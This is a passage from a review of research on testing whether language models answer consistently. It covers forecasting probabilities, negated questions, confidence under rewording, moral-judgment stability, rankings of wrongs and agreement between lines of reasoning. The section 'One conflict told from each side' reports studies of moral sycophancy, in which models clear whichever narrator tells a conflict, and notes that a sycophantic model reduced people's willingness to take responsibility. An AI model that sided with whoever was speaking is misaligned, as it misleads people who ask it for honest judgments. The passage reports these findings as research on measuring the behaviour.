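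They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Correlation with the Brier score | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
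| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test did, so it may work largely because better models do better at everything. The conditional rule did well on both sets of questions, but the best of ten rules will look good partly by luck, especially with so few forecasters.

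The conditional rule may also work well because a forecaster can't satisfy it by answering 50% to everything. Those answers satisfy seven of the ten rules, including negation, but they break the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and two others. These three rules had the highest correlations on the news questions, and two of them again ranked highest on the website questions. Rules seem to be better indicators of accuracy when a forecaster can't satisfy them without knowing anything.

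Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028. Testers can use them to find contradictions now, then measure accuracy once the outcomes are known.

### Complementary statements

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B). They were interested in simulations of public opinion, in which each simulated person is a model that reports a probability, reads its neighbours' reports, then reports again.

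The main test used 24 invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a box that holds either a red token or a blue one. One request gave the model a claim ("the token is red"), its own earlier probability and the probabilities of four peers. The matching request changed the claim to "the token is blue" and every probability p to 1 − p, so the information stayed the same. Half of the requests also included a record stating the actual colour.

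For every model, with and without the record, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by two to ten times as much as a paraphrase changed the answers. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, Qwen's paired answers added up to 1.19 on average, but the typical pair missed 1 by 0.33. The average is only 0.19 away from 1 because totals above and below 1 partly cancel out.

The failures were uneven, which the averages don't show. When Qwen could see the record, 215 of its 288 pairs added up to exactly 1. The average miss across all pairs was 0.17, so the other 73 must have missed by about 0.67 on average. In those pairs, the model sometimes came close to affirming or denying both outcomes outright. These failures fell mainly in three of the six kinds of situation, one of which used reversed relations ("A before B" and "B before A").

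Chance explains little of this. In a smaller test with the record in view, Qwen gave the same answer to each request 80 times out of 80. Llama's answers varied, but averaging them over 80 runs only reduced the gap from a total of 1 to 0.168, compared with 0.184 for single pairs. The word "not" doesn't fully explain the problem either. Replacing "blue" with "not red" made Qwen and Llama less consistent but made Gemma more consistent.

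The comparison with paraphrases isn't quite even, however, because a paraphrase changed only one sentence, while the complementary request also changed five numbers. Some of the gap may come from how these models handle the numbers. Paleka and colleagues' questions had no such numbers, and OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation rule on 58% of their website questions and the paraphrase rule on 56%. Complementary statements may not always reveal more inconsistency than paraphrases, especially in larger models.

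### Negated questions

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested negation without asking for probabilities. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions about facts, logic and pictures from six benchmarks, producing about 105,000 examples. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid would be a good answer. A model that answers "Madrid" to both has contradicted itself, so a tester can detect the error without an answer key. Yoon and colleagues used an answer key only to select questions that the model had first answered correctly.

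The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases, with Gemma 3 27B the lowest and Llama 3.1 8B the highest. Among the newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%.

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models and concluded that the negation weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favour another city, such as Paris. When the model strongly favours Madrid initially, the weakening may not be enough to change its answer. If models used their knowledge of the capital to rule it out, higher confidence would be expected to make repetition less common.

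Some of the failures may be reasonable guesses about what the writer meant. Few people want to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a reader might take "not" for a slip and answer the question the writer probably intended. A reader who was sure of the answer would be more likely to do this, so this explanation also fits the link with confidence. Giving the same questions to people would help to show how much of the repetition comes from misreading "not" and how much comes from guessing the writer's intention.

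### Inference with "probably" and "might"

Evidence about blame often comes in words instead of numbers, as when a witness says that the dispatcher "probably" saw the warning. Hasan and colleagues, whose 29 models did much worse with "not correct" than with "incorrect", wrote 14,320 prompts to test 13 patterns of inference that use such words. Ten are valid, such as concluding that the dispatcher might have seen the warning because she probably did. The other three are fallacies, such as concluding that two things are probably both true because each is probably true. If there is a 60% chance that the dispatcher saw the warning and an independent 60% chance that the driver was speeding, the chance of both is only 36%.

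Many models favoured one answer, yes or no, whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy separately for questions where the correct answer was yes and those where it was no, and kept the lower figure. A model that always answers yes scores zero on this measure, and one that guesses scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 67.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64.2%, though these scores again come from immediate answers without a chain of thought.

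Average accuracy can mislead. The smallest Qwen-3 model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, but its lower figure was 9.5%. It said yes to 99.7% of the valid conclusions and to 84% of their denials, so it must have accepted both at least 83% of the time. A tester could find those contradictions without knowing which inferences are valid.

One result probably reflects the questions more than the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fallacy 96.5% of the time when it concerned two people who would each probably attend a party, but 56.5% of the time when it concerned one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Hasan and colleagues treat the two versions as logically identical, but they differ if the presentation is at the event. Nobody can give the presentation without attending, so the chance of both is the chance of the presentation, and "probably"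 is correct.

### Confidence that does not depend on phrasing

If a model is 80% sure that the brakes failed, rewording the question shouldn't make it 60% sure. A firm that sends every answer below 75% confidence to a human reviewer would otherwise be letting the wording decide which cases get reviewed. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, express the requirement with a confidence function c. If x and x′ are two wordings of a question, and y and y′ are two wordings of an answer, then

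c(x, y) = c(x′, y′).

A model's stated confidence can meet this requirement just because it is high for almost every answer, right or wrong. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 facts, each in two wordings. Its stated confidence changed by only 0.025 on average between wordings. But the model stated almost complete confidence nearly all the time, even on questions it got wrong, so the figure had little room to change.

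They also had the model answer each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. This measure distinguished right from wrong answers much better, and it changed by 0.163 on average between wordings. Some of that change is chance. If the true share were 50% in both wordings, two estimates from 16 answers each would still differ by about 0.14 on average. Matta and colleagues reply that sensitivity to wording grew across six models when they increased the number of answers from 4 to 16, whereas chance differences should shrink with more answers.

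The same measure was also inconsistent on two-step questions, such as "Who manages the depot that the lorry left from?" Answering this requires knowing both the depot and its manager. If the tester names the depot, the model only needs to know the manager, so it should be at least as confident as before. The model was less confident on 31% of such questions, although small drops could again be due to chance.

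For Llama-3-8B, reasoning step by step reduced the average violation of the conditional rule from 0.244 to 0.144 but barely changed the model's sensitivity to phrasing (0.498 to 0.488).

### Repairing contradictions

The simplest repair is to ask about a claim and its denial and average the results. For the warning light, the denial's 0.45 implies 0.55 for "on", and averaging this with 0.70 gives 0.625. Imel and Qi show that the squared error of this average is always lower than the mean squared error of the two original answers by a quarter of their squared discrepancy, here 0.15²/4, or about 0.006. But the average can still be less accurate than the better of the two answers. If the light was on, 0.70 was closer to the truth than 0.625. When Imel and Qi fed repaired answers back into their simulated populations for five rounds, the result was more accurate than the better of the two original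 wordings for only one of the three models.

Paleka and colleagues got a similar result when they used the trader's consistent prices to correct GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the correction, but they didn't reliably become more consistent under other rules or more accurate.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, developed a repair for questions with three possible answers: true, false and unknown. Suppose the premises are that anyone who ignores a brake warning is responsible for a crash caused by the brakes, and that the dispatcher ignored one. Whether she is responsible for this crash is unknown, because nothing says that the brakes caused it. Whether she is not responsible is unknown too. The method works as follows:

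1. Ask the model about the claim and, separately, about its denial. If one answer is true and the other false, accept them.
2. If either answer is unknown, ask that question again and have the model name the missing premise if it still can't decide.
3. If only one answer is still unknown, work it out from the other. If the denial is true, for instance, the claim is false.
4. If both are still unknown, ask whether the premises prove the claim, and whether they prove the denial. Accept a yes to one and a no to the other, and otherwise keep unknown.
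5. If the model calls both statements true, or both false, show it the contradiction and have it choose.

Huang and colleagues tried this on 204 logic problems from the FOLIO benchmark. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2% to 49.0%. Chance would not easily explain either gain, but they amount to 9 and 14 problems. The starting scores were low because the models answered without a chain of thought and Claude initially answered "unknown" on three quarters of the problems. The problems were also written as logical formulas, which can be negated mechanically by adding "not", while the exact negation of an ordinary sentence may be unclear.

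The method took between four and five model calls per problem on average, instead of one. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with asking the original question the same number of times and taking a majority vote, a simpler approach that might produce some of the same gain.

The repair also made Claude more likely to answer true or false when the premises settled neither. Claude gave 22 more correct answers on problems that the premises settled, but on the 69 that they left open, its wrong verdicts of true or false rose from 13 to 21. GPT-5.2 gave eight such verdicts both before and after the repair. In the lorry case, this kind of mistake would mean blaming or clearing the dispatcher when the premises support neither verdict, and the answer would still pass the negation test.

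## Testing judgments of blame, duty and liability

Most questions about blame, like the dispatcher case, have no answer key, so a tester can check only whether a model applies the same standard of responsibility to the same facts.

Without an answer key, it is also harder to check that a reworded question is equivalent to the original. If rewording accidentally changes an arithmetic problem, someone can notice by solving both versions. With a question about blame, readers may disagree about whether one added word matters morally.

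### Changing the wording, the forum and the narrator

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) on 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Each model judged every original post three times, and the study used its most common verdict as the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote eleven altered versions of every post. Two reviewers read 100 of these versions and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict.

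| Change | Verdicts that changed | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% | Little or nothing |
| Rewriting in the first person without the forum's language, ending "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% | Nothing about the conflict |
| Rewriting in the third person, about "the main person" | 27.3% | Nothing about the conflict |
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% | The narrator's past conduct |
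| "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.6% | The other person's past conduct |
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% | Other people's opinions |
| "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% | Other people's opinions |
| "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% | The narrator's opinion |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% | The narrator's opinion |

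Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the 7.5% largely to chance, because the three runs of the original failed to agree on 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model. But three answers are less likely to match than two, so the two figures aren't comparable. By chance, a new run would differ from the reference only about one third to two thirds as often as the three runs fail to agree. Chance alone would therefore change about 1% to 3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 2% to 4% of Claude's, while trivial edits changed 7.3% and 7.1% respectively. Small edits do seem to have changed a few verdicts in every hundred, though some of the edits may not have been trivial. One removed sentence gave the narrator's age, height and weight in a dispute about body image.

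The larger effect probably has less to do with viewpoint than the researchers suggest. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewriting kept the narrator and removed the forum's language. This changed 21.3% of verdicts, and moving to the third person added only six percentage points. "Am I at fault?" is also a different question from the forum's, because someone can be at fault for an honest mistake without having been an asshole. Some of the changed verdicts may be a sensible response to that difference.

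Adding a fact about past conduct changed hardly more verdicts than adding a bare opinion. The sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the post ended by asking whether he had been wrong, but three blamed him when it ended with that sentence instead. Flattery can't explain this, since the verdicts moved against the narrator. What he did was the same in both versions, though a reader might infer from his certainty that he hadn't listened to her.

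Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions without changing the post. Asking for the explanation first, then the verdict, changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system message, the part of the prompt that a developer normally writes, changed 22.5%. They conclude that such choices matter more than changes to the story, but the two tests used different mixes of cases. The instruction test had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, while in the full collection 56% of verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were by far the most stable.

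The effect was clearest when the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, and another model classified their advice. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. So someone who only describes a quarrel to a chatbot is much less likely to be told they were at fault than someone who asks for a verdict.

### What ten pairs of paraphrases can show

Newer models seem more consistent in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026). The paper compares five models with reasoning off or nearly off ("instant") and with light reasoning ("thinking"). Madur wrote 100 moral scenarios, ten of them in two wordings, and had each model choose between two verdicts.

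| Model | Pairs with the same verdict, instant | Pairs with the same verdict, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ten pairs are too few to support Madur's conclusion that these models are substantially more robust to paraphrase than earlier research would have predicted. A model that changed its verdict on 15% of all such pairs would keep it on at least nine out of ten in 54% of tests this small. Even a perfect score is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a model that keeps its verdict on only 69% of pairs. The results do rule out gross instability, because a model that chose its verdicts by tossing a coin would score nine or more only about 1% of the time. Measuring a 5% rate of change to within two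 percentage points would take about 460 pairs.

The ten columns of results add up to 100 comparisons, and the judgment changed in six of them, but the comparisons involve only ten pairs of texts. The 6% rate is close to the 7.5% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for trivial edits on older models, so the two studies show no sign of improvement.

The same caution applies to a second finding. Madur varied traits such as race, nationality and criminal record in ten further scenarios, with three versions of each. With thinking on, the number of scenarios in which the verdict depended on the version fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. That is a difference of only one or two scenarios per model, though Madur calls it a substantial reduction. Presentation can still affect verdicts when models reason. Four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva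 tested changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

### One conflict told from each side

Moral sycophancy is siding with whoever tells the story. A model may be doing this if it tells the driver he did nothing wrong when he describes the crash, then tells the dispatcher the same when the dispatcher describes it. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested for it with 1,591 posts from the same Reddit forum, all of them posts where readers had sided with the narrator. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other person's side, and the tested model then judged whether the narrator of each version was in the wrong.

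Let s(p) be 1 if the model clears the narrator of post p and 0 if it doesn't, and let p′ be the rewritten post. For N pairs, the score is

S = (1/N) × Σ s(p) × s(p′),

which is the share of conflicts in which the model clears both narrators. Testing both sides helps to separate sycophancy from an unusual moral view. A model that disagreed with Reddit about who was wrong would still condemn one of the two. Across 11 models, the average score was 48%.

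Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with newer models on 1,000 of these pairs, comparing the consumer websites with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 43% of conflicts on its website and 82.3% through its API. In general, though, the websites scored higher on the forms of flattery in the study. Companies often add instructions to the models on their websites, so results from one kind of access may not apply to the other. Klem and Peters had also switched off DeepSeek's reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week project, reports less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

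Two models could both score 48% but behave very differently. One could clear every wronged narrator and 48% of the wrongdoers, while the other could clear 69% of all narrators at random. Reporting how often a model clears wronged narrators and how often it clears wrongdoers would distinguish the two.

A model that clears the narrator in both versions of a story isn't necessarily contradicting itself. In one pair that Klem and Peters quote, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out. The anger and the evening out are separate acts, and a reader could excuse both. The mother's version also calls her night out "much-needed", which helps her case. The original readers had picked a side, which makes clearing both narrators suspicious, but they never voted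 on the rewritten posts.

A tester could settle whether the model is consistent by also asking it, for each narrator's version, whether the other person was at fault. If it answers the driver's version with "You weren't at fault, the dispatcher was" and the dispatcher's version with "You weren't at fault, the driver was", the two verdicts contradict each other. If it tells both narrators that nobody was at fault, it has been consistent.

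In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants and found that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility.

### Ranking one wrong above another

A standard of responsibility should rank wrongs. If a model judges ignoring a brake warning worse than speeding, and speeding worse than filing an inspection report late, it should also judge ignoring the warning worse than filing the report late. This property is called transitivity, and a model that violates it can't be ranking the three acts by how wrong they are.

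Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models with one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven moral principles such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the model had to choose the morally worse act. The researchers used six groups of descriptions, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 complete sets of choices across the five models. They recorded the probabilities of the two answers instead of sampling, and applied three tests of transitivity.

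| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits every choice, with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking fits every choice, with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The last requirement is stricter than the first. Suppose a model ranks A as worse than B in 90% of its rankings, and B as worse than C in 90%. Both must hold in at least 80% of the rankings, and in all of those A is worse than C. A model that judged A worse than C only 60% of the time would meet the first requirement but not the last.

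A result of 36 out of 60 is far above chance, though Wasson and colleagues emphasise how weak the rankings are. Coin tosses would produce a transitive set only 0.24% of the time, because only 7! of the 2²¹ possible sets of choices match a ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first requirement in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six.

The order of presentation is a bigger problem. Swapping the two descriptions in each pair changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physically harming someone went from the worst wrong to the second mildest, and the whole ranking nearly reversed. A model that always picked the first description would also reverse its ranking if the pairs listed the seven principles in a fixed order. Its choices would be perfectly transitive in either order, so testers need to run both to detect the problem.

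When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share a clear ranking, in which physical harm was the worst wrong and disloyalty the mildest. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can create an order that no single set has, as an invented example shows.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
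| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The first set forms a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The second forms the reverse cycle, yet the average of the two ranks A above B and B above C. Averaging over the two presentation orders is still a fair way to cancel a preference for the first option, but a user normally asks in only one order. All five models answered without reasoning, so these results may not hold for models that reason first.

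### Responsibility, fault and consequences

A model can seem to apply two standards when the questions are about different things. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients needed the same kidney. Patient A had no history of harmful habits, while Patient B had, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. They tested seven of the models with and without reasoning. They also compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

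The models and people rated B's responsibility for the habit almost equally, at 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, while the models chose to allocate it at random in 82.6% of trials. The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7). Their answers don't show a double standard, because someone can hold a patient responsible for an illness and still believe that blame shouldn't decide who gets treatment.

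The models still preferred chance when the option was reworded. In a follow-up, five models chose "decide randomly" 79.3% of the time, "leave it to chance" 77.8% and "flip a coin" 73.5%. They chose "decline to choose" 59.1% of the time, but that option isn't equivalent because it leaves the kidney unallocated.

Hosseini and colleagues also report that models are much less willing to say that B was at "fault" for missing the transplant than that B was "responsible" for it. This difference almost disappears when the cases are more closely matched. On average, the models' ratings are 32% of the way up the scale for fault and 59% for responsibility, while people's are 64% on both. But the responsibility average includes patients who continued the habit after diagnosis, and the fault average includes patients who couldn't easily have known the risk. For patients who had stopped, the models' responsibility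 rating was 2.92 out of 5, or 48% of the way up. For patients who had stopped and had known the risk, their fault rating was 3.82 out of 7, or 47%.

The models' average rating of the patient's responsibility for the habit was 6.38 out of 7 when the patient knew the risk, and 3.87 when neither the patient nor most people in the community had easy access to that information. People's average ratings barely changed. Asking each question in a separate conversation changed the models' ratings by about 0.56 points on average, so the models responded much more to the patient's knowledge than to how the researchers ran the test. Whether knowledge should matter that much is a moral question, but most theories of blame treat it as relevant.

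Details of the cases explain an apparent inconsistency in one model's choices. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose at random between smokers and non-smokers who needed a kidney or lung cancer treatment, but it favoured the non-smoker in 85% of trials involving hip replacements. In the hip replacement cases, smoking hadn't caused the illness but could complicate recovery from surgery, which is a medical reason to consider it.

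### Questions of legal liability

Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether models would still separate responsibility from consequences if the question were one of legal liability.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models give the same answer when an identical question is repeated. The researchers drew 500 hard questions about which party should win from real cases, each with the facts and both parties' arguments. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all showed repeat disagreement, sometimes naming a different winner even at temperature zero. These models date from 2024, so the finding may not describe current ones.

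*Caveat Lector* (2024), a discussion of language models in legal practice, partly defends inconsistent answers. It argues that a legal question may have several viable answers, and that comparing the model with lawyers wouldn't settle the matter because lawyers also disagree. But disagreement among lawyers or judges does little to justify one model giving different answers to the same question. The model could instead set out both arguments each time and state how strongly it favours one. Courts also have rules for handling doubt. In most civil cases, a claimant loses if she can't show that her version is more likely than not, so even a doubtful case usually has a definite result.

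### A double standard or a response to new facts

In the lorry case, a tester can separate the two by independently changing the storyteller and a relevant fact, such as whether the workshop had told the dispatcher to ignore the warning light. The tester writes four versions, each stating that both people accept the facts, so the model has no reason to trust one narrator less. These invented figures show how often the model might blame the dispatcher.

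| | No advice from the workshop | Workshop told her to ignore the light |
|---|---|---|
| The driver tells the story | 90% | 50% |
| The dispatcher tells the story | 60% | 20% |

The advice is a new fact, so it is defensible that it lowers blame by 40 points whoever tells the story. But changing the storyteller also moves the verdict by 30 points when the facts stay the same, which is a double standard. If the advice had lowered blame only from 90% to 85% in the driver's version, there would be a second double standard, because the advice would count in the dispatcher's favor mainly when she mentioned it herself.

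If the firm's rules made the workshop, not the dispatcher, responsible for acting on warnings, a model should be less likely to answer that she neglected her duty, but its answer about causes should stay the same.

Added remarks are harder to classify. "I've sent lorries out with that warning before" could reasonably count against the dispatcher, because it suggests a habit, or slightly in her favour, if nothing had ever gone wrong. "Everyone at the depot says I did the right thing" is evidence only if her colleagues know something the story leaves out. "I don't think I did anything wrong" adds almost nothing about the crash. To avoid excusing any result afterwards, the tester should write down before the test whether each remark may raise blame, lower it or do neither, and then count only the changes this list doesn't allow.

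### Whether wavering reflects real moral ambiguity

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva see much of the instability as a sign of genuine moral ambiguity. The posts on which a model's verdict varied between identical runs were also the ones on which it changed most after edits, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed more than half the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. (These figures can't be averages over the same changes as the overall rate of 12.4%, because together with the study's 30% for verdicts against the narrator they would imply at least 18%. The order of the categories is still plausible.)

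Ambiguity probably explains where many of the changes occur, but the correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They are partly circular because they measure the model's own uncertainty rather than disagreement among people. A model can also judge a contested question consistently. In Madur's study, the five models disagreed with one another on 21 of the 100 scenarios in instant mode, but no model varied its verdict across three identical runs on more than seven scenarios.

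Ambiguity also doesn't easily explain the direction of the changes. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 went the other way. The researchers had chosen cases so that GPT-4.1 initially blamed the narrator in half of them, so about as many verdicts could change in one direction as in the other. Close cases alone should produce a more even split. Cheng and colleagues found that models cleared both sides even in conflicts where the forum's readers had clearly favoured one, though some of those conflicts may have been closer in the rewritten posts than in the originals.

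A model can consistently answer that the dispatcher's case is unclear and explain which fact or principle would decide it. Tests that allow only "at fault" or "not at fault" rule out this answer, so they may make a model look less consistent than it is. To measure how much of the inconsistency comes from ambiguity, a researcher could ask people to vote on both the original and the altered stories. If models changed their verdicts nearly as often on stories where 95% of people agreed as on those where people were evenly split, ambiguity would explain very little of the inconsistency.

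## Testing whether different lines of reasoning agree

A model can give the same answer every time but support it with reasons that can't all be true. For example, it might always blame a dispatcher, but explain once that she saw a brake warning and ignored it, and another time that she never saw it but should have checked. Testers look for such conflicts by having a model reach one answer in several ways, putting its own intermediate results back into a problem, or comparing the reasons it gives on paired questions.

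### Several routes to one answer

A consistency test should compare two lines of reasoning only if valid reasoning along either one must lead to the same answer. Suppose a model is asked whether a dispatcher is at fault for a lorry crash. Reasoning from her job and reasoning from what would have happened if she had kept the lorry in the yard can lead to different answers, because one concerns her role and the other concerns causes. A tester can make them equivalent by stating a rule, for example that she is at fault if her job included acting on warnings, she ignored one, and the crash would not have happened if she had acted on it. The model can then check the three conditions in any order and should reach the same verdict.

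Equivalent lines of reasoning are easier to find in mathematics. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They arranged the worked examples in the prompt in eight orders, had the models rewrite each question, and posed the questions in 11 languages. Their consistency score is the share of solutions that give the most common final answer, averaged over the problems. If six of eight solutions to a problem give 272 and two give 160, that problem scores 0.75.

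Every model scored above 0.9 when only the order of the examples changed. Scores were lower for rewritten questions and lowest across languages. Larger models were generally more consistent.

Much of the disagreement between languages probably reflects how well the models know them, rather than different lines of reasoning. Phi3-7B solved 89.2% of the school problems in English but 5.2% in Telugu, probably because it couldn't follow the Telugu questions. On harder, machine-translated problems, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 58.6% in English, 44.0% in Swahili and 9.6% in French. The same model scored 77.6% in French on school problems translated by people, so its low French score on the harder problems is more likely due to a fault in the translation or grading than to poor French.

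Rewriting questions has a similar problem. Accuracy usually fell when the models saw only the rewritten question, and Lai and colleagues suggest that some information had been lost. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 63.2% to 23.8% on the harder problems. Lost information can't fully explain that drop, because the model scored only 22.0% when it also saw the original question.

In one of their examples, a student called Kimo has three one-hour classes on each Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and two two-hour classes on each Tuesday and Thursday. The correct total over a 16-week semester is 272 hours. In German, Qwen2.5-72B totalled the first group of days (9 hours), then the second (8 hours), and multiplied 17 by 16. In Chinese, it worked out the hours for each kind of day and combined them in a single sum. In English, usually its best language, it added 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and answered 160.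 The model answered correctly in nine of the 11 languages.

The German and Chinese routes hardly differ. Lai and colleagues compared final answers and did not measure how much the solutions varied, so their scores show how consistent answers are when the input changes, whether or not the reasoning changes too. A tester who wants different routes can ask for them, for example by having the model total each group of days over the whole semester (9 × 16 = 144 and 8 × 16 = 128) and then add the two.

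Reordering the premises of a problem can also change the line of reasoning a model follows. Suppose a problem says that a van weighs 2 tonnes, a lorry weighs four times as much as the van, and the load weighs half as much as the lorry. A model can calculate each weight as it reads. If the statements are reversed, it has to go back to the earlier ones. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* that a small mathematics model was less accurate on average when the facts came in random or reversed order, especially on problems with more steps.

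*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences. It described an invented map of 20 places in three ways, giving either each place's coordinates, its position relative to one central place, or the steps from each place to the next. Each description contains enough information to work out the same map. The table shows how often three models got the east–west relation between two places wrong.

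| Model | Coordinates | Relative to the centre | Chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 4.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o did worse than chance with the chain. It may have reversed directions or left answers out, rather than lost track during a long calculation. The two reasoning models did much better, though even o4-mini got 3.2% of the north–south relations wrong with the chain.

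### Substituting the model's own result

A model that reasons in steps should get the same final answer if a tester replaces one step with the model's own result for it. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this kind. For example, a tester asks the model for (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), asks separately for 2 × 3, and then replaces 2 × 3 in the original problem with the model's answer. If the model answered 6, the new problem is 6 + (6 / 2), and its answer should match the answer to the original.

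| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Own result + (6 / 2) | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Do the last two answers match? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Model B gets the part right but the whole wrong. Model C gets both wrong but is consistent, because its answer of 8 follows from its answer of 5 for 2 × 3. Model D's correct answer to the whole sum can't have come from its answer to the part. Chen and colleagues count A as consistent and B and C as inconsistent, and they leave out cases like D. Their score therefore mixes consistency with accuracy. A test of consistency alone would pass A and C and fail B and D.

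The researchers gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 models 400 nested sums with numbers up to 999. Even the best models were consistent less than half the time, and in 90% of the failures they made the same kind of mistake as B. The models had to answer immediately, so the results are weak evidence about current models that write out their steps.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could pick their own continuation of a text from five options. Most GPT-3 models did no better than chance, and the best chose correctly 26% to 37% of the time. GPT-4 reached 59.9% in one setting. Giving a model another case in a new conversation is therefore a better way to learn what it would have answered than asking it to predict its own reply.

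Testers can also use substitution on questions of blame, because it needs no answer key. They could ask whether acting on brake warnings was the dispatcher's job and, if the model says yes, add that to the original question as a stated fact. If the model then blames the dispatcher instead of the driver, it probably hadn't taken her job into account the first time. But if the model was only 60% sure about her job, the stated fact removes that doubt, so some change may be reasonable. The test is fairer with intermediate answers that the model gives almost every time. Matta and colleagues apply the same idea to confidence in their questions about the depot manager.

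### Contradictory reasons on paired questions

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it states what determined the answer. One plausible explanation is not enough to judge faithfulness, but comparing two can reveal a problem.

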